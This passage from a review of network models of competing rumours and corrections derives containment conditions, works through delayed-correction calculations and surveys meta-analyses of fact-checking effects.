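and a fact-checker with the rest of the probability β. So β sets how fast people hear about the subject, while a tilts them towards one side. Believers and fact-checkers both forget with probability p_f and become unaware again. Believers who haven't forgotten check the hoax with probability p_v.

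The result from 2015 is that the hoax disappears if p_v is above a critical value, and that this value doesn't depend on the spreading rate β. This is surprising if you are used to epidemics, but a short derivation explains it. Suppose that believers have become rare, so nearly everyone who knows about the subject is a fact-checker. In a steady state, the number of unaware people who take up either message at each step must equal the number of people who forget, which is p_f times the number of fact-checkers. Each believer attracts newcomers (1+a)/(1−a) times as strongly as a fact-checker does. So each believer recruits p_f(1+a)/(1−a) new believers per step, and the chance that a believer stops believing is p_f + p_v(1−p_f). The hoax dies out if recruitment is below loss, which gives

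$$p_v > \frac{2a\,p_f}{(1-a)(1-p_f)}$$

With a higher β, people become informed sooner and fewer are unaware, but forgetting still determines the number of newcomers at each step. For the same reason, the number of neighbours does not affect the result either.

Tambuscio and colleagues then reduced the number of unknowns by setting p_v = 1 − a, on the grounds that people are less likely to check something that sounds true. Substituting this into the inequality gives their condition for the hoax to die out:

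$$p_f \le \frac{(1-a)^2}{1+a^2}$$

For a hoax with a credibility of 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.25/1.25 = 0.20, so the hoax disappears as long as people have at most a 20% chance of forgetting it per step. At a credibility of 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.01/1.81, or about 0.006, so the hoax disappears only if that chance is at most about 0.6%.

Forgetting helps the hoax in this model, whereas it ended rumours in the one-message models. The correction gains people when they check the hoax and loses them only when they forget that they checked it, much like the one-way drift towards the truth in the 2SIH2R model. If nobody forgot, every believer would eventually check and the hoax would die out.

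A critical p_v can't exist for very believable hoaxes, although the paper reports that one always does. With a credibility of 0.9 and a forgetting probability of 0.1, the inequality requires p_v to be above 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even if every believer checked the hoax at the next step, it would gain believers faster than it lost them.

A second problem is that believers check at the same rate whether or not anyone around them has heard of a correction. Fact-checks therefore never run out, which favours the correction.

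### Groups that rarely meet

In their 2018 paper, Tambuscio and colleagues mainly asked whether segregation helps a hoax. They split the population into a gullible group, which finds the hoax more credible, and a sceptical group, and varied the share of connections that stay within a group. With a forgetting probability of 0.1, more segregation meant more believers. But with a forgetting probability of 0.8, segregation made no difference to the total number of believers.

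They explain that when people forget slowly, the sceptics are mostly fact-checkers, so links between the groups carry corrections to the gullible. When people forget quickly, the same links carry the hoax to the sceptics. They suggest that slow forgetting fits conspiracy theories and fast forgetting fits hoaxes about celebrity deaths.

Applying the condition above to each group separately makes the result clearer but weaker. The simulations behind the "no difference" finding used a credibility of 0.4 for the sceptics. If the sceptics were completely cut off from the other group, they would eliminate the hoax at forgetting probabilities up to 0.31. They can therefore eliminate it at 0.1, and they have corrections to offer the other group. Because they can't eliminate it at 0.8, the hoax persists in both groups whether or not they mix, and segregation makes little difference.

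In another set of simulations, the sceptics had a credibility of 0.05, and their limit was 0.90. Even at a forgetting probability of 0.8, fewer sceptics believed the hoax when the groups were more segregated. Whether segregation matters therefore depends on how sceptical the sceptics are as well as on how fast people forget. The limits of 0.31 and 0.90 are calculated from the published condition, and the paper uses no data from real communities.

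### When checking costs something

Believers in the hoax model check at a fixed rate, whereas *Debunking Rumors in Networks* (Merlino, Pin and Tabasso, 2020) lets people decide how much to check. Half the population is inclined to believe the true message and half the rumour. The first time people hear either message, they choose how much effort to put into verifying it. They learn the truth if they succeed and go with their inclination if they fail. They then repeat their opinion to others until they leave the population and are replaced.

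In this model, the rumour survives whenever the truth does, unless verification always succeeds. Hearing the truth alerts people to the dispute, and those who are inclined towards the rumour and fail to verify which message is true end up believing the rumour. A correction can therefore create believers in the falsehood, so the two messages don't compete as two viruses do.

The share of people with any opinion settles at 1 − 1/(λk), where λ is the rate of communication divided by the rate at which people leave. The relative prevalence, which is the ratio of people holding the rumour to people holding the truth, is

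$$\frac{\text{rumour}}{\text{truth}} = \frac{1-h}{1+h-2q(h-\ell)}$$

where h is the success rate in verifying messages that go against a person's inclination, ℓ is the success rate for agreeable messages, and q is the share of meetings that take place within a person's own group. Neither λ nor k appears on the right. If people talked to each other more, both messages would gain in proportion.

Whether the correction appears to contain the rumour can depend on what you measure. If h is 0.5, ℓ is 0.2 and q is 0.6, 44 people hold the rumour for every 100 who hold the truth. When λk is 1.25, 20% of the population has an opinion and about 6% hold the rumour. When λk rises to 5, 80% have an opinion and 24% hold the rumour, four times as many as before, although the relative prevalence is unchanged.

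The amount of communication doesn't affect verification either. People check more when a message is more likely to be false, which depends on the mix of messages in circulation, not their number. So if the rumour became rare, people would have less reason to check what they heard, and the rumour would recover. Merlino and colleagues find that adding partisans, who never check anything, also changes the incentives to verify.

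It also explains their result that a temporary information campaign, a burst of true messages, has no effect on the long-run ratio. The campaign doesn't change how much effort checking takes or what people gain from it, and new people keep arriving who face the same decision as before. A campaign could still do a lot of good in the short run, which may be the only period that matters for a short-lived falsehood.

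Lowering the cost of verification does work in this model. The table uses one of the paper's verification functions, in which effort e succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−e). Everyone is 80% confident in their inclination, and 60% of meetings are within a group. The cost is per unit of effort, on a scale where holding the right opinion is worth 1. The figures are calculated from the paper's equations.

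| Cost of effort | Success in verifying unwelcome messages | People holding the truth for each person holding the rumour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0% | 1.0 |
| 0.18 | 36% | 1.4 |
| 0.15 | 63% | 2.3 |

At all three costs of verification, nobody checks messages they already agree with. Raising the share of meetings within a group from 60% to 75% would lower the last figure from 2.3 to 1.8, because people would hear fewer of the messages they check. Merlino and colleagues show that this effect of segregation can weaken or reverse when people also check agreeable messages, because people in a closed circle learn to trust that circle less.

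They use the model to interpret Facebook's 2017 decision to stop marking posts as disputed and instead show links to articles disputing them. They treat a flag as one more true message and a link as something that makes checking easier. This reading is reasonable, but the model doesn't test it. They also point out a case in which more communication does hurt. If time spent reading messages leaves less time for checking them, checking becomes harder as the volume rises, and the rumour gains relative to the truth. This possibility is important if AI greatly increases the volume of content.

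The model depends heavily on people being unable to show that they have checked. Merlino and colleagues note that the rumour would always die out if people could prove what they knew or see each other's inclinations. They also assume that people never revise an opinion once formed, so a later correction cannot change their minds.

### Who speaks first

None of the conditions above comes from observing people. Krishna and colleagues' model has narrower rules, but they compared it with experiments. In their model, a false reassurance competes with a true warning about a coming disaster. As in the hoax model, an undecided person is drawn to each message in proportion to the number of neighbours spreading it, and a bias factor makes each reassuring neighbour count for more than a warning one. People can also take up either message spontaneously, at a low rate.

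This model also lets people stay silent. Each person has a fixed tendency to self-censor and a level of confidence that rises when neighbours voice the same opinion and falls when they voice the opposite one. People speak only while their confidence exceeds their tendency to self-censor. Those who stay silent persuade nobody, and their neighbours may wrongly conclude that few people share their view.

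In the main experiment, 1,240 people recruited online played an evacuation game in 54 groups: 24 of 10 people, 16 of 20, 8 of 40 and 6 of 60. Each player had $2 and 75 seconds to decide whether to evacuate, which cost $1. Players who stayed kept the $2 if no disaster came and lost it all if one did. Players who avoided the disaster also earned 10 cents for every group member who made the right choice, which gave them a reason to be honest. Each player could send "Safe" or "Danger" signals to four neighbours. One person in each group knew whether the disaster would happen, and only that person's neighbours knew who the informed player was. Disasters struck in half of the sessions.

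At the start, about 18% of players sent a signal, and most of those signals were "Safe" even when disaster was coming. In the disaster sessions with 60 people, 95% of the early signals were "Safe". These false signals came from players who didn't know whether it was safe and guessed hopefully, so the experiment is closer to a rumour than to a disinformation campaign.

Krishna and colleagues ran their model on the same networks and compared it with the players' behaviour on the time at which each message peaked, its final share and its whole path over time. They found no statistically significant differences except in groups of 10, where the final share believing "Safe" in the disaster sessions differed, as did the paths over time for both signals.

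This support is weaker than it sounds. There were only three disaster sessions with 60 people, compared with 12 with 10 people, and a test with so few sessions can easily miss a difference. The model failed where the test had the most data. The starting signals for each condition also came from the experiment itself, so the model had to predict only what happened afterwards.

The bias factor, 1.3, comes from 168 people who played alone. Among those who had no information, 57.2% stayed, which Krishna and colleagues treat as a measure of optimism. But with $2 at stake and evacuation costing $1, staying is the better choice for anyone who thinks a disaster is less than 50% likely. Some of these players may have stayed for that reason, in which case the factor overstates their bias.

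In a further experiment, 626 people played four rounds in 40 groups, with disasters in different orders. The researchers fitted two extra parameters to one round of one sequence and kept the rest of the data for testing. Good outcomes made groups noticeably more optimistic in later rounds, while repeated disasters reduced their optimism only a little. A disaster in the first round had a much bigger effect than a later one. A population that has ignored a few warnings without harm may be harder to correct the next time.

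The authors then used the model to ask who should spread a warning. They simulated networks of 1,000 people in which 5% started with the warning and 5% with the reassurance. The table gives the share of people who ended up correctly informed.

| Who starts with the warning | Sparse network | Dense network |
|---|---|---|
| People most prone to self-censorship | 31% | 24% |
| Randomly chosen people | 43% | 38% |
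| People least prone to self-censorship | 51% | 53% |

The number of initial messages is the same in every row, so the difference comes entirely from who held them. Adding outside experts who never fall silent also helped the correction. In a sparse network, experts equal to 2% of the population, with only four connections each, were enough to change the outcome. In a dense network, getting half of the population correctly informed took experts equal to 5%, unless the experts had as many connections as everyone else.

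The first speakers matter partly because, under this model's rules, people never forget a message or switch to the other, so they permanently keep whichever one reaches them first. In the model of Prakash and colleagues, everybody eventually forgets, so the effect of the same head start would fade. Real people fall somewhere in between, and a correction's chances depend on how readily they forget or switch.

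The table lists what each model requires for the falsehood to die out or to end with a smaller share than it otherwise would.

| Model | Condition for containment | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| One shared network, Prakash and colleagues | Dies out if R_C is above 1 and above R_F | Ratio of transmission to forgetting for each message |
| A separate network for each message, Ye and colleagues | Dies out if the correction starts from a favourable position, on networks where either can win | Both networks and the starting shares |
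| Lasting opinions, Takiguchi and Nemoto | Dies out if R_C is above 1 and above R_C→F; if the falsehood meets its own two conditions, the correction also needs a large enough starting share | Appeal of the correction to its own supporters, and the starting shares |
| Holding both messages, Di Ciocco and colleagues | Smaller share if people tire of both messages; dies out only if chance favours the correction | Strength of the link between the messages, and how fast people resolve the contradiction |
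| Hoax and fact-checkers, Tambuscio and colleagues | Dies out if p_v is above 2a·p_f/((1−a)(1−p_f)) | Credibility, forgetting and checking, but not the spreading rate |
| Costly verification, Merlino and colleagues | Never dies out while the correction circulates, unless verification is perfect; smaller share relative to the correction if people verify more | Cost of checking, and how much people mix with the other group |
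| Bias and self-censorship, Krishna and colleagues | Smaller share if early spreaders hold the correction and are willing to speak | Who starts with each message, and the strength of the bias |

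## Does a better-connected network favour the falsehood?

Published models differ on the effect of extra connections. Wang, Qing and colleagues found that a rumour has more influence when the average degree is higher, and Hasan and colleagues found that it spreads faster. Merlino and colleagues found that the ratio of rumour to truth stays the same however many people each person meets. In the hoax model of Tambuscio and colleagues, the condition for the hoax to die out depends on neither the spreading rate nor the number of connections. But Karimi, Oliveira and Pacheco (2024), in *Misinformation Dissemination*, ran the same hoax model and found more believers in denser networks.

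The disagreement comes partly from measuring different things. When Wang, Qing and colleagues vary the degree, they plot only the people spreading the rumour, so their figure can't show whether the truth gained as much. Hasan and colleagues compared average degrees of 20 and 50, and their claim is about speed. Merlino and colleagues complain that empirical studies of online communication often follow rumours alone. In their model, more meetings make both messages more common, so such a study might wrongly conclude that the rumour was gaining on the truth.

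### Counting contacts instead of hours

In the 2SIH2R equations, k multiplies every move that requires a meeting. Three moves happen without one: hesitants make up their minds, spreaders forget, and rumour stiflers drift towards the truth. To see what k does, measure time as T = kt, which counts connection-hours instead of hours. A person with 16 connections gets through as many connection-hours in one day as a person with 8 gets through in two. In the one-message model of Nekovee and colleagues, the equation for spreaders becomes

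$$\frac{ds}{dT} = \lambda\, i s - \alpha\, s(s+r) - \frac{\delta}{k}\, s$$

The degree no longer appears in the terms for meetings and now only divides the forgetting rate. The same happens in the 2SIH2R model, where k divides the rates of the three spontaneous moves.

A higher degree speeds up the whole process, which is why the rumour ended sooner in the simulations of Wang, Qing and colleagues. It also leaves less time between contacts for people to change state spontaneously. Two of these spontaneous changes help the truth, because some hesitants become truth spreaders and rumour stiflers drift to the truth. Having less time for these changes is probably part of why the rumour had more influence at higher degrees.

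The second effect levels off, because each doubling of k only halves what remains of the spontaneous rates. In the earlier one-message example, with λ = 0.2, α = 0.1 and δ = 1 per day, the message eventually reaches 58% of people at degree 10, 80% at degree 20, 88% at degree 40 and 91% at degree 80, and it can never exceed 94%. These figures are calculated from the equations, not taken from published results. At the default settings of the 2SIH2R model, where both reproduction numbers are above fifty, forgetting already matters little at a degree of 8, and extra connections mainly speed up the spread.

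### Two messages and no forgetting

The simplest competition has no spontaneous moves at all. People take up whichever message reaches them first and keep it. With f and c for the shares holding the falsehood and the correction, and i for the share of ignorants,

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \lambda_F k\, i f, \qquad \frac{dc}{dt} = \lambda_C k\, i c$$

Dividing one equation by the other removes both k and i. What remains links the final shares to the starting shares f₀ and c₀:

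$$\left(\frac{f}{f_0}\right)^{\lambda_C} = \left(\frac{c}{c_0}\right)^{\lambda_F}, \qquad f + c = 1$$

The number of connections doesn't appear in the formula for the final shares, so it can't affect them. Suppose the falsehood and the correction start together, the falsehood with 0.01% of the population and the correction with 0.1%. If they are equally contagious, the ten-to-one ratio never changes and the correction ends with 91%. If the falsehood is 20% more contagious, the correction ends with 73%. Both results are the same whether each person has 4 connections or 400.

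### When the correction starts late

Corrections usually start after the falsehood. The table shows the final share holding the correction when it starts late, calculated from the same equations with the starting shares above and a transmission rate of 0.05 per connection per hour for both messages.

| Average degree | No delay | 5-hour delay | 10-hour delay | Longest delay that still leaves the correction with half |
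|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91% | 79% | 58% | 11.5 hours |
| 8 | 91% | 58% | 16% | 5.8 hours |
| 16 | 91% | 16% | 0.4% | 2.9 hours |

The correction and the falsehood are the same in every row, but ten hours amount to 40 connection-hours at degree 4 and 160 at degree 16. With no correction to compete with, the falsehood multiplies by about e^(λkD) during a delay of D hours. The degree k and the delay D are multiplied together in the exponent, so doubling either one sets the correction back by the same amount. A 5-hour delay at degree 16 therefore gives the same figures as a 10-hour delay at degree 8.

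Starting the correction with more people can make up for a delay only up to a point. To get back to 91% after ten hours, the correction would have to start with 0.7% of the population at degree 4 and 5.4% at degree 8. At degree 16 it can't get back to 91%, because the falsehood already holds 23% of people by then. Even if everyone else began spreading the correction at once, it would end with 77%.

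As noted earlier, mean-field equations exaggerate early growth. On a random network where everyone has exactly k connections and neighbours rarely know each other, a message that nobody forgets grows at a rate of λ(k−2) instead of λk. Recalculating the 10-hour column with this rate gives the correction roughly 79%, 33% and 1%. These figures are higher than those in the table but fall just as steeply as degree increases. Clustering would slow both messages further and would probably weaken the effect of degree, because many of the people told the falsehood during its head start would already have heard it.

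Hasan and colleagues simulate the second message's late start by giving the first message ten spreaders per million people and the second only one, at both degree 20 and degree 50. But a tenfold lead takes less time to build in a better-connected network. In the table's example, it takes about 11.5 hours at degree 4 and under 3 hours at degree 16. The same lead therefore represents a shorter delay at degree 50 than at degree 20, so the comparison understates how much a high degree helps a falsehood whose correction takes a fixed number of hours to write.

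Some delays shorten when a falsehood spreads faster. If fact-checkers act only once it has reached, say, 1% of the population, they will notice it sooner in a better-connected network. The correction then starts with 0.1% against 1% and ends with only 9% at every degree. Higher degree hurts the correction through the part of the delay that doesn't shorten, such as the time spent finding documents, phoning sources and editing.

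The result also depends on people keeping the first message they adopt. If everyone eventually forgets, as in the model of Prakash and colleagues, a head start delays the outcome but does not change it. The head start matters most for falsehoods that do their harm before many people forget.

### Why a head start does little in the verification model

The falsehood's lead hardly matters in the model of Merlino and colleagues, even though people there also keep their first opinion for life. This is because half of the population is inclined to believe the truth. When people in that half hear the rumour, they learn that there is a dispute, form the opinion that the rumour is false, and start repeating the truth, so the spread of the rumour leads to corrections even without a fact-checker.

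The ratio of rumour-holders to truth-holders approaches its final value quickly. In the earlier example, it settles at 44 rumour-holders for every 100 truth-holders. If everyone with an opinion initially holds the rumour and the verification rates stay fixed, the equations give 48 for every 100 by the time the number of people with an opinion has grown a hundredfold. Extra connections make that growth happen sooner but do not change the ratio at that point.

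The disagreement with the delayed-correction example is therefore about where corrections come from. If ordinary people can recognise a falsehood and answer it as soon as they see it, connections spread the answers as fast as the falsehood, and Merlino and colleagues are right that easier communication alone can't explain a relative rise in rumours. If somebody must first spend hours establishing the facts before correcting it, connections favour the falsehood. Ordinary people may be able to correct a claim that a well-known living person has died, since many of them can check it at once, but a fabricated leaked document usually needs the slower investigation.

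### Connections can also help the correction

Forgetting adds an effect that can go in the opposite direction. If people forget both messages at the same rate, each message's early growth rate is proportional to the amount by which its reproduction number exceeds 1. If that number is 1.5 for the falsehood and 1.2 for the correction, the falsehood's growth rate is two and a half times the correction's. By the time the falsehood has multiplied 10,000-fold, the correction has multiplied only about 40-fold.

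Doubling everyone's connections raises the reproduction numbers to 3 for the falsehood and 2.4 for the correction. By the time the falsehood has multiplied 10,000-fold, the correction has multiplied about 630-fold. With very many connections, the correction's figure approaches 1,600-fold. In a sparse network, the less contagious message gains spreaders barely faster than it loses them, and extra connections widen that margin considerably. They help whichever message is less contagious, which could equally be the falsehood. These figures are calculations and cover only the early phase, when few people have heard either message.

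Takiguchi and Nemoto's model is a second case. In the earlier table, a correction with a reproduction number of 0.9 among its own supporters stopped circulating and left some silent believers in the falsehood. If a quarter more connections raised all four of the model's reproduction numbers by a quarter, that 0.9 would become 1.125. The correction would then keep circulating and, by the published conditions, no believers in the falsehood would remain.

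### Why denser networks help a hoax

The two results from the hoax model seem to contradict each other. Both use the same rules, under which an unaware person with several informed neighbours is no more likely to take up a message than one with a single informed neighbour.

Even in sparse networks, people with no informed neighbour are too rare to explain much of the effect of density. Karimi and colleagues set β at 0.5 and the chance of forgetting at 0.1 per step, so about five-sixths of people are informed at any time. In a random network with an average of six connections per person, only about one person in 150 would have no informed neighbour.

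The better explanation is that credibility counts only when a person hears both sides. This is an inference from the models' rules, not a finding of either paper. Somebody with only one informed neighbour adopts that neighbour's position, whether or not the hoax is believable. A credible hoax gains its advantage among people who have both a believer and a fact-checker as neighbours, and people with more neighbours are more likely to have both. The condition derived earlier from Tambuscio and colleagues' model assumes that everyone sees the two messages in the same proportions as the whole population, which is true only when people have many neighbours.

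The effect can be calculated. Let n be the number of informed neighbours that an unaware person has, and suppose that just one of them is a believer. With a as the hoax's credibility, that believer is more likely to win the person over than he would be if both messages were equally credible, by a factor of

$$A(n) = \frac{n(1+a)}{n(1-a)+2a}$$

A is 1 for one neighbour and approaches (1+a)/(1−a) as the number of neighbours grows. The published condition uses this limit. Karimi and colleagues used a credibility of 0.3 and a 5% chance of checking per step. At each step, a believer then stops believing with probability 0.145 and recruits 0.1 × A(n) new believers, so the hoax survives only if A(n) is above 1.45. The last column of the table is for the case where every unaware person has exactly n informed neighbours, drawn at random.

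| Informed neighbours, n | Advantage of a lone believer, A(n) | Share believing the hoax in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 3 | 1.44 | 0% |
| 4 | 1.53 | 10% |
| 5 | 1.59 | 15% |
| 10 | 1.71 | 22% |
| Very many | 1.86 | 27% |

So both papers can be right. The published condition describes the bottom row, where adding neighbours changes nothing. Karimi and colleagues simulated networks of 1,000 people, some of them sparse enough to fall in the middle rows, where adding neighbours matters a lot. The number of informed neighbours also rises slightly with the spreading rate, so the spreading rate matters a little in a sparse network too.

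This also makes sense of their most striking result. They split the population into a majority and a minority that differed only in how densely each was connected, with few links between the two. When the minority was 20% of the population and its members became more densely connected, the share of believers in the majority rose from around 2% to 10%, although nobody in the majority had gained a connection. At the settings they report for that case, members of the majority had about six connections each on average, fewer than one of them to the minority. The majority was therefore only a little above the point where the hoax dies out, which made it sensitive to a small, steady supply of believers from outside. If its members had had fifty connections each, the share of believers would probably have changed much less.

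The 2% they found is well below the table's 15% for five informed neighbours. Real neighbours are not random samples of the population, and in a network of 1,000 people a barely surviving hoax can die out by chance. The table is more reliable for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Karimi and colleagues warn that even sceptical people may be trapped in dense communities and help to spread misinformation. In this model, this happens to sceptics who live among credulous people. If everyone gave the hoax a credibility below about 0.18, A(n) could never reach 1.45, and the hoax would die out at any density.

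### Hubs

The average degree says little about a network in which a few people have hundreds of times as many connections as everyone else. When degrees are unequal, Nekovee and colleagues showed, a message can take off if

$$\frac{\lambda}{\delta} \ge \frac{\langle k\rangle}{\langle k^2\rangle}$$

Here ⟨k⟩ is the average degree and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of its square. Squaring gives the best-connected people most of the weight. If everybody has 7 connections, λ/δ must be at least 0.14 for the falsehood to spread. If 99% of people have 5 connections and 1% have 205, the average is still 7, but the threshold drops to 0.016, so a falsehood one-ninth as contagious can spread. Comparing the average degrees of the two networks would miss this difference.

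Researchers often describe online networks as scale-free, which means that the number of people with k connections falls off slowly, as a power of k. There is no typical number of connections, and a few hubs have enormously many. In the scale-free networks that Nekovee and colleagues studied, the threshold for a rumour to spread shrinks towards zero as the network grows. It is then nearly impossible to get a falsehood's reproduction number below 1, the strictest of the three meanings of containment, unless something removes the hubs or changes their behaviour. The correction's threshold shrinks too, so even a dull correction can keep spreading.

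Hubs speed up the spread of both falsehoods and corrections. Nekovee and colleagues compared a scale-free network, which has hubs, with a random one, each with a million people and an average of 7 connections. When spreaders stopped only by forgetting, the rumour took nearly twice as long to reach half the people in the random network as in the scale-free one. By the argument about connection-hours, a fixed delay in answering a falsehood should put a correction at a greater disadvantage where there are hubs, even if the average number of connections is the same.

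Hubs can make a rumour spread faster and peak higher yet reach fewer people in the end. When spreaders stopped only because they met others who already knew, the rumour reached fewer people in the scale-free network than in the random one. Hubs hear the rumour early and pass it on to many people, but they also keep meeting people who have heard it, so they soon stop. Each hub that stops closes many routes at once. When hubs were connected to other hubs, as they tend to be in social networks, the rumour spread faster at first. Its final reach was slightly smaller when the transmission rate was below about 0.5 and larger when the rate was above that.

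### A threshold for the whole network

Averages over groups of people still ignore who is connected to whom. *Analysis of the effectiveness of the truth-spreading strategy for inhibiting rumors* (Yang and colleagues, 2017) gives each person separate rates for hearing, believing and forgetting, and gives the rumour and the truth their own networks. As in the theorem of Prakash and colleagues, a network's largest eigenvalue (its spectral radius) replaces its average degree. When the rumour's transmission and forgetting rates are the same for everyone, it dies out if the transmission rate times the largest eigenvalue of its network is below the forgetting rate.

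Yang and colleagues present this as a way of judging whether spreading the truth will stop a rumour, but both of their criteria for a rumour's end require it to be unable to sustain itself on its own network. Such a rumour would die out even if nobody corrected it. The theorems don't cover the case that matters for containment, in which the rumour and the truth could each survive alone. Yang and colleagues list a criterion for the two persisting together as future work. Their advice to present a convincing account of the truth as early as possible is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the theorems.

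Their simulations give some idea of what happens in that case. They used 4,096 random combinations of rates on a scale-free network of 100 people, starting with one believer in each message. The rumour alone survived in 43% of the combinations, the truth alone in 43% and both in 11%. On a small-world network, where most links are local and a few are long-range, the figures were 40%, 40% and 16%. Neither network favoured the rumour, as you would expect, because both messages had the same network and the same start, so any advantage had to come from the randomly drawn rates. A test of whether hubs favour falsehoods would have to give the falsehood better access to them or an earlier start.

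Their simplified, mean-field version of the model, which treats neighbours' states as independent, matched the exact process well for a message that died out but poorly for one that persisted. Mean-field estimates of how many people will hold a surviving falsehood are therefore less reliable than predictions that it will disappear.

### When connections aren't contacts

Every result so far assumes that a person with twice as many connections makes twice as many contacts. *Unifying Markov Chain Approach for Disease and Rumor Spreading in Complex Networks* distinguishes two cases. In one, each spreader contacts one neighbour per time step, as in a phone call or a private message. In the other, each spreader reaches all neighbours at every step, which the paper describes as a better fit for Twitter, where every follower receives a post.

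The threshold for spread depends heavily on whether a spreader reaches one contact per step or all of them. Suppose a spreader has a 20% chance of stopping at each step and everyone who takes in the message passes it on. If the spreader reaches one contact per step, the message spreads in any connected network when the chance of transmission per contact is above 25%. If the spreader reaches every contact, the threshold is 2.5% in a network where everyone has 10 connections and 0.25% where everyone has 100. These figures are calculated from the paper's formulas. A larger contact list may not help a falsehood spread through one-to-one messages, but it helps a great deal if the falsehood is posted to a public feed.

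Real feeds lie somewhere in between. The earlier Twitter study of divided attention suggests that λ tends to fall as k rises. If doubling everyone's connections halved λ, λk would stay the same and degree would no longer affect the delayed-correction example, so the correction would have 58% after ten hours in every row. Whether a better-connected network favours falsehoods therefore depends on how many people actually see each post.

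### How connected are the people who share falsehoods?

The equal-degree models all assume that a falsehood's spreaders are as well connected as everyone else. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, examined about 126,000 stories that some 3 million people tweeted between 2006 and 2017 and that fact-checking organisations had judged true or false. People who spread the false stories had fewer followers, followed fewer accounts and had joined Twitter more recently. The false stories still travelled farther and faster, so their advantage didn't come from well-connected sharers. In the models' terms, the simplest explanation is a higher λF.

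A later reanalysis is consistent with this. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) compared true and false stories that had reached similar numbers of people and found that most of the differences in the shape of their spread disappeared. We would expect this if both kinds of story moved through the network in the same way but people were readier to pass on the false ones.

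A few accounts do most of the sharing, so the typical sharer gives an incomplete picture. DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter*, found that the accounts that consistently posted a disproportionate amount of material from unreliable sources included pundits with large followings, unreliable news outlets and influencers. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, followed 664,391 registered US voters during the 2020 election. Of these, 2,107 (0.3%) accounted for 80% of the fake news the group shared, and they reached 5.2% of registered voters on Twitter.

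These findings are compatible with those of Vosoughi and colleagues, who describe the people who passed on particular debunked stories, most of whom share such things rarely. The other studies count links to unreliable websites, most of which come from a handful of committed accounts. These supersharers also seem to differ from other users at least as much in persistence as in reach. They appeared to be people repeatedly retweeting by hand, not software. In the equations, their persistence corresponds to very low rates of forgetting and stifling, which a higher average degree can't represent.

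Karimi and colleagues cite several Twitter studies that link denser networks to more misinformation. One of them, *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* (Chen, Pacheco and colleagues, 2021), used automated accounts that behaved neutrally but began by following different news sources. The accounts that started with conservative sources ended up in denser communities and saw more low-credibility content. Density and politics varied together, so the study can't show whether density contributed to the difference.

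Shao, Hui and colleagues (2018), in *Anatomy of an online misinformation network*, mapped two million retweets from the six months before the 2016 US election. Links to fact-checks became rarer towards the most densely connected core of the network, where there were almost none. If no corrections circulate in the core, models in which both messages share one network don't apply there, and extra connections inside it speed up only the falsehood.

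## How much do corrections change what people believe?

In most of the models, someone who believes the falsehood can come to believe the correction and start spreading it when it reaches them. This combines three assumptions: the correction changes the person's mind, the change lasts, and the person goes on to tell others. Researchers have tested the first many times, the second less often and the third hardly at all.

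### Changing minds in experiments

In a typical experiment, researchers show a false claim to two randomly chosen groups, show a fact-check to one of them, and ask everyone how true the claim is. To compare experiments that use different rating scales, they divide the difference between the groups' average ratings by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings vary, and call the result d. If d is 0.3, a random person who saw the fact-check has a more accurate belief than a random person who didn't about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the fact-check had no effect.

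*Fact-Checking* (Walter, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) combined 30 studies of political fact-checks, with 20,963 participants, and found an average effect on beliefs of 0.29 standard deviations (d = 0.29). The effect was weaker when fact-checkers graded a claim on a scale of truthfulness, refuted only part of it, or checked an election campaign statement. People's existing beliefs, ideology and knowledge also weakened it substantially.

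In 2020 Porter and Wood ran the same experiment in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom, with around 2,000 people in each. According to IFLScience's *Factchecking is actually very effective in challenging disinformation*, one group saw only false claims, another saw the claims and then the fact-checks, and a third saw neither. On a five-point scale, the fact-checks made beliefs more accurate by 0.59 points, while the false claims alone made them less accurate by 0.07. Most of the false belief that the fact-checks removed must therefore have been there before the experiment.

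An older meta-analysis, *Debunking* (2017), reports the opposite pattern, with falsehoods changing beliefs more than corrections did. Across 52 samples with 6,878 people, d was between 2.41 and 3.08 for the falsehood and between 1.14 and 1.33 for the correction. The results probably differ because the studies used different material. Many laboratory experiments use invented news reports, about which participants have no earlier opinion, so one false sentence can determine everything they believe about the event. Porter and Wood used claims already in circulation, which many participants had presumably heard and either accepted or dismissed. If so, a newly invented event gains believers much more easily than an old rumour does, and a correction wins back only some of them.

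Hasan and colleagues assume that nobody moves directly from the correction back to the falsehood, and neither result tests this. Testing it would require an experiment in which people accept the correction first and encounter the falsehood afterwards.

### The meta-analysis that found nothing

In 2023 Chan and Albarracín combined 245 effect sizes from 75 studies in a meta-analysis of corrections to false claims about science, on subjects such as vaccines and climate change. They concluded that debunking was, on average, unsuccessful. After they fixed some coding errors, the average effect was d = 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero.

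Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, attributed this result to averaging two different quantities. Suppose belief in a falsehood averages 20 out of 100 among people who never saw it, 70 among people who saw it, and 40 among people who saw it and then a correction. The correction removed 30 points of the increase and left 20. Chan and Albarracín counted the reduction as positive and the remaining increase as negative, so this fairly successful correction would enter their average as +30 and −20, for a mean of 5.

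Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, reanalysed their data and separated the effect of the correction (d = 0.48) from the belief that remained (d = −0.39). He warned against citing either average because the studies differ too much for it to be meaningful.

In their *Reply to* Butler and colleagues (2025), Chan and Albarracin put the correction effect at 0.39 and said they had never suggested corrections had no effect. They defended the pooling partly by noting that only 28% of the experiments measured both quantities. Measuring both requires three groups, as in *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, where some people saw nothing, some saw a falsehood, and some saw a falsehood and its correction.

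Their other defence was publication bias. Studies in which a correction failed seem to be missing from the literature, as do studies in which little false belief remained. The first gap means 0.39 is probably too high. But averaging two numbers that err in opposite directions doesn't give a good estimate of either, so Butler and colleagues are right about the main point. Corrections work on scientific claims, with an effect not far from the one for politics.

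Belief in conspiracy theories seems to be harder to change. Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work best*, reports a meta-analysis by Stasielowicz in which the average effect was 0.16 and interventions differed widely. Fact-checking and offering an alternative explanation worked better than most.

### What a correction leaves behind

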